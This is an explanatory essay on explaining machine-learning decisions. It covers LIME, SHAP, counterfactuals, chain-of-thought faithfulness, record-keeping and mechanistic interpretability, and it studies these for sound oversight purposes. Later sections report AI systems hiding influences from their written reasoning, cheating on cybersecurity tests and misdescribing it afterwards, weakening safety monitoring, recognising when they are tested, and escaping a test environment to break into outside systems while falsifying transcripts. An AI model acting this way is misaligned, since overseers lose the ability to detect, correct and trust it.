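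The formula is a local surrogate, a stand-in for the model near one case. The refused applicant has only four variants, which are the rows of the table. If LIME weights all four equally, the best fit is 0.4A + 0.3B, which is wrong by 0.1 for every applicant and gives her a risk of 0.7. If it gives almost no weight to the applicant with neither factor, who is least like her, the fit approaches −0.3 + 0.6A + 0.5B. This is right for the other three applicants but gives the one with neither factor a negative risk. Both formulas describe the same model and the same refusal, and they differ only because the weighting setting was changed.

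A case with hundreds of features has far too many variants to try, so LIME draws a sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling adds uncertainty to the result. Ribeiro and colleagues point out other limits. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain that, because the colour is in all of them. If the model's output bends sharply even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit it. They suggest measuring the fit and reporting it with the explanation, which would at least warn the applicant about that error of 0.1.

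### SHAP

SHAP takes its arithmetic from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the features of a single prediction. The method starts from a baseline, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the output. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With the applicant who has neither factor as the baseline, the calculation is:

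| Order | Change from the missed payment | Change from the other loan |
|---|---|---|
| Payment first, then loan | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Loan first, then payment | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.3** |

The shares, called attributions, add up to 0.7, the difference between the baseline risk of 0.1 and her risk of 0.8. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive attributions has all three of the following properties. First, the attributions and the baseline add up to the model's output. Second, an absent feature has an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution does not fall. LIME with its usual settings can break these rules, as it did when it estimated her risk at 0.7 instead of 0.8. Twenty features have about a million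 combinations, so software usually estimates the attributions from a sample of them.

SHAP's attributions are unique only after somebody has chosen the baseline, which in practice is usually an average over a set of reference cases. This proof therefore does not show that they are the correct explanation, although users of SHAP sometimes read it that way. If the lender compares her with an applicant who has missed a payment but has no other loan, the missed payment gets an attribution of 0 and the loan gets 0.5. If the lender compares her with someone who has another loan but no missed payments, the missed payment gets 0.6 and the loan gets 0.

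Even with the baseline fixed, the attributions leave out something she needs. Suppose a second model simply adds the factors: risk = 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.3B. From the same baseline, SHAP assigns her factors the same attributions under this model, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Applicant | First model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1, approve | 0.1, approve |
| Missed payment only | 0.3, approve | 0.5, refuse |
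| Other loan only | 0.2, approve | 0.4, refuse |
| Both | 0.8, refuse | 0.8, refuse |

She might ask whether the lender would approve her if she paid off the other loan. Under the first model her risk would fall to 0.3 and the lender would approve her, but under the additive model it would fall only to 0.5 and the lender would refuse her again. The explanation "0.4 for the missed payment, 0.3 for the loan" fits both outcomes, so she cannot use it to decide whether to pay off the loan.

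The first model adds 0.2 for a missed payment, 0.1 for another loan, and a further 0.4 when an applicant has both. SHAP splits that 0.4 evenly between the two factors, which hides the fact that removing either one would remove all 0.4. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead. It proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. Telling her that 0.4 of her risk came from having both factors would have answered her question. But 20 features form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of all sizes, so a method has to pick a few groups and leave out the rest.

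### When attributions are no better than guessing

Two yes-or-no factors make a very small example, and a defender of SHAP could call it contrived. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general, under these conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. Linear means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP meets both requirements, as does Integrated Gradients, another common method for neural networks.
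- **The inputs are continuous**, like income. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete inputs that take more than a few values, so the yes-or-no example above illustrates the theorem but does not fall under it.
- **The baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood of the case in question.** A single distant training example is enough.
- **The model could have been any of a rich family of functions**, including those made of straight pieces joined end to end. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

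Under these conditions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the family has both. Suppose a model estimates risk from income alone. It gives the baseline, a person who earns €20,000, a risk of 0.7, and the applicant, who earns €40,000, a risk of 0.5. Because the method is complete, income must get an attribution of −0.2, whatever the model does between those incomes. In one such model, risk falls steadily as income rises. In another, it drops to 0.3 at €30,000 and then climbs, passing 0.5 at €40,000. A small pay rise would lower the applicant's estimated risk under the first model and raise it under the second.

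Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Across the whole family of models, the test's guaranteed rates of being right in the two situations add up to no more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves. They mention medical researchers who took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's measured outcome. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow from the values alone.

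This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of simple curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and used attributions to predict, for 20 examples per dataset, whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. LIME and methods that use the slope of the output could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

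The theorem does not apply to linear models, which attributions do identify, or to questions about extremely small changes, which the slope answers. It also does not cover LIME or counterfactual explanations, and proofs that cover every kind of explanation need a different argument. SHAP's numbers correctly divide up a difference from a baseline, but people go wrong when they use them to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, though the applicant's question about her loan takes only one run.

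### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and was told that an income of £45,000 would have secured a loan. To produce such an explanation, software starts from the applicant's data and searches for the smallest change that gives the desired output. For neural networks, it can use techniques that researchers developed to fool image classifiers, which also look for the smallest change that alters an output.

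Under the first model, the search finds that removing either the other loan or the missed payment would have been enough for the lender to approve the refused applicant. Under the additive model, she would have needed both changes. So a counterfactual can distinguish two models that have identical SHAP attributions. It is also faithful to the model about the change it describes, provided that the lender ran the model on the altered data.

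A counterfactual explanation compares only two points and leaves out everything else the model does. Somebody also has to decide what "smallest" means, and there is no obvious way to compare €5,000 of extra income with one fewer missed payment. The applicant cannot undo a payment she missed in March. Paying off the other loan might empty her savings account, which a larger model would probably count against her.

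Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They accept that a single counterfactual may point to a fact that is correct but impossible to change, and suggest offering several. But there can be a great many counterfactuals for one decision, and the lender chooses which ones to offer.

### When the lender picks the explanation

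In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, where the person explaining and the person asking have opposed interests. An engineer looking for a fault in her own company's model is in a cooperative setting. A bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue for discrimination is in an adversarial one, because the bank would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use against it.

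A bank in that position doesn't need to lie. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, only many plausible summaries, and that the bank has several ways to get one that suits it:

- **It can choose the method.** On a standard dataset, more than 100 different counterfactuals were available for each person. When Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one prediction about a person's income, the methods disagreed about which features mattered.
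- **It can choose the settings**, such as how strongly LIME favours nearby variants.
- **It can choose the model.** Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet had different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. A bank could train several models of equal accuracy and keep the one with the most convenient explanations.
- **It can choose the reference cases.** In the small model above, a lender that wants to avoid an argument about the missed payment can compare the applicant with someone who has also missed one. It can then truthfully report an attribution of zero.

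Another of their experiments suggests that some explanations depend little on what a model has learned. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96 per cent accuracy, then trained it again after replacing the diagnoses with random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart, so a doctor who saw only the explanations might not have noticed that one classifier was useless.

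A court could appoint an examiner to check the bank's explanations, but she would have to be able to run the model. She could then test it on applicants she chooses and look for discrimination directly, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that she should ignore the bank's explanations. Their conclusion seems right for an examiner, but it is less useful to an applicant, who usually cannot run the model and has only the bank's letter.

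### What a partial explanation can still do

An explanation can expose a mistake without being complete. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk in the format of the messages and would probably have failed on messages from anywhere else.

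LIME did not have to be exactly right, because it only pointed the researchers to a possible problem, which they could confirm by counting words. In other experiments, people with no expertise in machine learning used LIME's explanations to pick the better of two classifiers and to improve a poor one by removing misleading words. These settings are cooperative, since everyone wanted to find the fault, and Bordt and colleagues agree that post-hoc methods are useful in such settings.

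An applicant who disputes a decision most needs a statement she can check. The woman whose file wrongly recorded a second missed payment can disprove that entry once she sees it, however the model combined it with the rest of her file. She can also check a counterfactual. If the lender writes that it would have approved her without the other loan, she can pay off that loan and apply again. If nothing else has changed and the lender still refuses her, either its statement was false or it has changed its model, and she can ask which. She cannot check an attribution of 0.3 in this way, because it does not commit the lender to anything she could observe.

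Bordt and colleagues write that in adversarial settings explanations given after a decision are "either trivial or harmful". This is persuasive for attributions but too strong for counterfactuals. A lender with 100 counterfactuals to choose from will not send a rejected applicant the one that mentions her postcode, so she won't learn that people in the next street get loans on the same income. But the counterfactual it does send may be true, and may get her the loan. A company can therefore owe her a list of the data it used and a truthful counterfactual, while a regulator looks for discrimination by testing the model on thousands of cases.

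### Language models that write out their reasoning

Many language models give reasons in ordinary words, but those reasons can leave out something that affected the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the final answer. The model generates this text a piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can affect the answer. In this respect it is better evidence than an account constructed afterwards. But the question also remains in the input throughout, so something in it can change the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

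Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash, a ByteDance model, to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion in 53.9 per cent of cases, and hints that appealed to consistency in 35.5 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

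These rates depend partly on how acknowledgements are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A five-point difference between two models therefore means very little, though the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is too large to dismiss on these grounds. A model that often acknowledges one kind of hint may also rarely acknowledge another. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. On 445 logic puzzles, the model's reasoning acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

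Even the best of these rates is hard to apply to ordinary use, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer, having added it themselves. A hospital that reads a model's reasoning about a patient doesn't know what to look for. If the reasoning mentions the patient's age and blood pressure, the hospital can't tell whether the referring doctor's name also affected the answer unless it changes the name and runs the model again.

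Users often see even less than the researchers did. Young counted keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint and then suppress it, but much of the gap may arise simply because final answers are short and leave out most of the working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, examines the same gap. It also describes an experiment in which researchers measured activity inside models and found that the models had settled on an answer early but continued to generate reasoning. Anyone who sees only the final answer misses most of this evidence. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the raw text, while Anthropic offers full or summarised text for some models and omits it by default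 for others.

A model's own account of its actions, given afterwards, is unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found models breaking the rules of its cybersecurity tests and then asked them about it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Such an answer is another output that the model generates from the text in its context.

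Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot solve a problem without it. If a model can multiply two long numbers only by writing out the steps, the steps are part of how it gets the answer. Monitors may not be able to rely on this in future. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

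OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text, the skill taught in the first stage of training. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) had already reported in September that outside safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text.

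### What to record at the time

Running the model again is the best check on almost every explanation above. After the event, an investigator can do this only if the operator kept the right records. For a lender that uses a language model to assess applications, they would include:

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The complete input, including hidden instructions and any documents the system added | A false entry in a file, or a stray sentence in an instruction, may have decided the case |
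| The exact version of the model, with a stored copy of its weights | The lender may have retrained or replaced it since |
| The settings and the random seed | The same input can give different outputs |
| Every tool call, with what the tool returned | The model may have acted on a search result that no longer exists |
| The output, and any change a person made to it | The decision the applicant received may not be the one the model produced |

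The random seed is the starting number from which a computer derives its "random" choices. Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant in seven runs out of ten and approving her in the other three. Without the seed, an investigator can estimate these odds by running the model again many times, but cannot reproduce the run that decided her case. Young set the randomness to zero and fixed the seed so that others could repeat the experiment. Even then, results are not always identical, because different hardware can round numbers slightly differently and change which word the model chooses. The operator should therefore keep the output itself, along with any reasoning text the model wrote.

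Logging tool calls matters most for agents, which are models that act through other software over many steps. Suppose an agent reads a wrong price on a supplier's website at step 12 and uses it to place an order at step 90. The supplier may have corrected the page by the time anyone investigates, so a log containing only the order would make it look as though the model invented the price. An investigator can find the error in minutes if the log also contains the page as the agent saw it.

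With complete records, the investigator can also change one detail and rerun the case. She can remove the second missed payment from the applicant's file, or correct the price at step 12, and see whether the outcome changes. A stored SHAP chart would not let her do this. Many companies would need the developer's help to rerun a case, because the models they use run on the developer's computers. They can log what they sent and received, but only the developer can keep the old weights. A log that gives only the product's name may not identify which version produced the output.

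The operator may also be tempted to edit the log after an accident. If the operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to each day's log, as Kroll and colleagues proposed for decision rules, it cannot later alter an entry without detection.

Access to a model and its records does not guarantee an explanation. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its own agents weakened its safety monitoring, and ABC News reported that the company had no satisfying explanation.

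## How much of a deep network can researchers read from the inside?

Most of the methods above measure how a model's output changes when its input is changed. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what a network computes from the numbers inside it. These include the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a particular input. Neither the weights nor the activations come with labels. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

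### Why single neurons rarely have one meaning

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, makes a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes on the result, called its activation. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers collect the inputs that produce its highest activations. If these are all pictures of dogs, "dog" is a reasonable label.

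Often no label for a neuron seems reasonable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things polysemantic. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

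The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Suppose two neurons have to store three concepts: dog, invoice and Tuesday. If one neuron's activation is the horizontal axis of a graph and the other's is the vertical axis, each concept can have an arrow of length 1 that points 120 degrees away from the other two:

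dog = (1, 0); invoice = (−0.5, 0.87); Tuesday = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several concepts are present, the network adds their arrows together. To read a concept back, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's pair, then adds the results.

| Concepts present | Activations | Reading for dog | Reading for invoice | Reading for Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
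| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Invoice | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Dog and invoice | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The departures from 1 or 0 are interference. With one concept present, the stray readings are negative, and the network can remove them by treating negative readings as zero. With two present, each comes through at half strength, and with all three the arrows cancel. This matters little if the concepts rarely coincide. If each appears independently in one input in 100, two or more appear together in about three inputs in 10,000. Larger networks, with thousands of neurons, also have far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons, and such directions interfere much less than these three.

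The first of the two neurons would be hard to interpret alone, since it is positive for dogs and negative for both invoices and Tuesdays. The weights become misleading too. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied connections that are useless or harmful to a model's behaviour and arise because concepts have to share space. Two concepts that never occur together can have a strong connection of this kind, which a reader would naturally mistake for part of the computation.

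### From activations to features and circuits

If the hypothesis is right, decoding a network means finding the arrows. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of patterns:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train the second network to rebuild each set of activations by adding up patterns from a list much longer than the number of neurons. Penalise it for errors and for using many patterns at once.
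3. For each pattern, collect the texts in which it is most active, and give it a label.

Researchers call these patterns features, the same word they use for inputs such as income, although nobody chose these patterns in advance. Anthropic's interpretability researchers extracted features from a one-layer model in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024, according to the index of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where they publish their work.

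The penalty for using many patterns can lead a dictionary to include a separate entry for a combination of concepts. A dictionary with entries for dog, invoice and Tuesday needs two of them to rebuild (0.5, 0.87). Adding a fourth entry, "vet's bill", reduces that to one, so the penalty favours the larger dictionary if vet's bills are common. Researchers cannot tell from the activations alone whether the network has three concepts or four. Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers, among the known faults of these dictionaries.

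To explain a behaviour, researchers then link features into a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one identifiable task. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that a feature typically combines a great many neurons, so a circuit can become too large to handle. Their remedy, the transcoder, learns to produce a layer's output from its input by way of a few features, and can stand in for that layer. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes replacing every layer of GPT-2, an old and small language model, with stand-ins of this sort. The resulting circuit describes the stand-in, so it raises the same doubt about faithfulness as LIME's local formula. (Researchers can also train a model with most of its weights fixed at zero, which makes its circuits smaller from the start.)

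Researchers test a circuit mainly by deleting parts of the network. The circuit is enough to produce a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is deleted, and it is necessary if deleting it stops the behaviour. Researchers can also turn a single feature up or down, which they call steering, and see whether the output changes as their account predicts.

### A circuit for wrong answers

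Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used steering to test an account of an odd behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they gave it. When they added a sentence before each question to suggest that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Either guessing or deliberately answering half of the questions wrong would produce a score like that.

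The researchers traced the errors to the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones. A score determines how much information each head takes from each earlier word. Features that respond to harmful content interacted with features linked to refusal and lowered the score of the correct answer, so the heads that normally pick it out took little from it. A single refusal feature was responsible for this effect, and when the researchers suppressed it, accuracy rose to 93 per cent.

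The model's wrong answers fell from about 67 to about nine, so the account covers about 87 per cent of the errors. That is an unusually good result for a circuit in a commercial model, though Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat it as preliminary. Suppressing refusal might also have restored accuracy by some other route, so they tested rival explanations, such as that the model represents the wrong answer as correct in a harmful context.

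The account covers one kind of error in one question format. It doesn't explain how the model finds the right answers, and nine errors remain. More general methods have a lower success rate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used circuit tracing to follow the steps of the same model's computation on single prompts, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

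### More than one explanation can fit

More than one circuit can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output.

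There are several ways to compute XOR. One is "at least one of the inputs, but not both". Another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These give the same answer for all four possible pairs of inputs but go through different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual approaches. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tested every circuit that could be made by removing neurons and connections from the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, wherever its activations allowed. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total for a network with seven working neurons.

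In the other approach, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They change one of the algorithm's intermediate steps, make the matching change to the neurons, and check that the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Many of the 45,000 accounts probably differ only in small details, so that total overstates how much they disagree. The finding that two different algorithms both pass a strict causal test is harder to dismiss. Preferring simpler accounts did not narrow them to one. Using a bigger network made the problem worse, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the middle layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical tasks at once did reduce the number of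 accounts, up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

A language model is very different from a network for XOR, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink at that scale, but they want someone to demonstrate it. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that is larger than the XOR one and distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. An exhaustive search of a large network is not feasible.

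This should make people wary of claims to have found *the* explanation of a behaviour. It matters less for a claim like that of Goel and colleagues, because suppressing their feature removes most of the errors however many other explanations fit the model. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. The problem is harder for an auditor, because finding and disabling one circuit behind a dangerous behaviour does not show that the model has no other route to the same result.

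### Translating activations into text

Features and circuits take an expert a long time to interpret, so researchers have built tools that describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. Its developers train it on cases where they already know the answer, for instance because it was in the instructions they gave the other model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) see this as a basic limit, because people most want to use an oracle where nobody knows the answer, and it has had no training on such cases.

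Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder, does not need known answers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns a set of activations into a few paragraphs of text. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding the verbaliser more the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals. The trained autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, on a scale where always guessing the average would score zero.

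A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information, but the sentences in it can still be false. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, since the reward for reconstruction does not require readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the verbaliser for drifting from them. The tool still makes plain errors. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words.

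Researchers check important findings by other means, such as editing the tool's text and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text indicated that the model had "rabbit" ready as a rhyme before it began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and used the difference between them to steer the model. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The text had therefore captured something that affects the output, though the failures suggest that it missed part of it.

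Researchers can also check a tool's output against the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's text suggested that the model had picked up on hints that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The tool's text prompted the search that found this evidence, much as LIME prompted Ribeiro and colleagues to count the word "Posting".

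Claims about what a model represents but never writes down, such as that it is being tested, are the hardest to check because nobody has an independent record to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the tool's reports vary as they should. Testing comes up more often in reports on test transcripts than in reports on real conversations, and less often after researchers make a test more realistic. These results support the reports as a group, but any single report could still be wrong.

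Other tools give shorter readings, such as the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

### The turn away from complete explanations

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. Nanda explained the change in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it tried to improve their reconstruction scores, but it learned little about whether they were useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, they were good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but simpler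 methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

Nanda's favourite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do nothing wrong in tests for misaligned behaviour, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Without needing a dictionary or a circuit, researchers recorded its activations for a prompt that described a test and for one that described a real user, and subtracted one set from the other. By steering with the difference, they could make the model behave as though it were not in a test, which made the tests informative again.

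A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while turning activations into text was going well. The change was more urgent because written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

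Cammarata thinks the field gave up too early. Researchers first presented one circuit, which Cammarata helped discover, as an example of superposition because a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now believes that they misread it, and that the messy neurons in the image model they studied came from flaws in its design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret.

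Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main function (counting positive and negative activations separately), about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Most neurons that look polysemantic began with one function, which then broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), argues that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

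Under superposition, the concepts that share a neuron should often be unrelated, like dog, invoice and Tuesday, whereas Cammarata expects a family resemblance. The 90 per cent figure cannot settle this yet, because it comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata says, depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. It is also hard to test whether concepts are related, because someone who looks hard enough can find a connection between most pairs.

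If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons instead of a stand-in that might misrepresent it. That would be a large gain, but they would still have to work out how more than a million labelled neurons combine to produce an answer. The XOR network suggests that there may be more than one valid account of this. It had tens of thousands, even though every neuron in them had a clear meaning as a logical step.

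### Audits before release and investigations afterwards

The same tools can provide evidence before or after a system acts. Anthropic investigated the Russian answers during its audit of Opus 4.6 before release, when it could still correct the model. Such an audit can reveal that a model treats an input as a test, which its output might never show. But like ordinary tests, it examines only the inputs that auditors choose. To rule out deception on untried inputs, auditors would need something close to the complete account that both teams have stopped pursuing.

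After an incident, an investigator can ask a narrower question because the input is known. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might just be confused, and people are unlikely to respond properly until someone can show what happened and why. Lindsey reports a growing need for such forensic work after incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. If someone has kept the complete input and the weights, an investigator can recompute the activations, so the operator does not have to store them.

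In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Without access to the model, the investigators could not recompute the activations behind any line of the transcripts.

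## Is full transparency of a deep model impossible?

Full transparency means an account of a model's behaviour that is completely faithful and that a person can understand. The weights and the code that runs them are already completely faithful, because anyone who has both can compute the model's output for any input. The only doubt is whether a person can understand a completely faithful account.

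Nobody can understand a large model by reading its weights. A language model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per weight. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) estimates that a person reading day and night at normal speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about 14 years. People can memorise far less than that. The world record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

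People who call full transparency impossible may mean that no account short enough to read can be completely faithful to the model. They may mean that a good account exists but would take too much computing to find, or that people could not understand it even if they had it. These claims need separate arguments, because each could be true of a model while the others are false.

### Why a much shorter account must be wrong somewhere

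The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A model's complexity is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, because a program in the new language can begin with a translator for the old one.

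Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler program g that imitates a model f. According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, if the complexity of g is lower than that of f by more than a constant, the two give different outputs for at least one input. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so f could be no more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

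The proof is so short because the definition does most of the work. A model's complexity is the length of its shortest perfect description, so any shorter description must be imperfect. (If the same programming language measures both programs, the proof doesn't even need the constant.)

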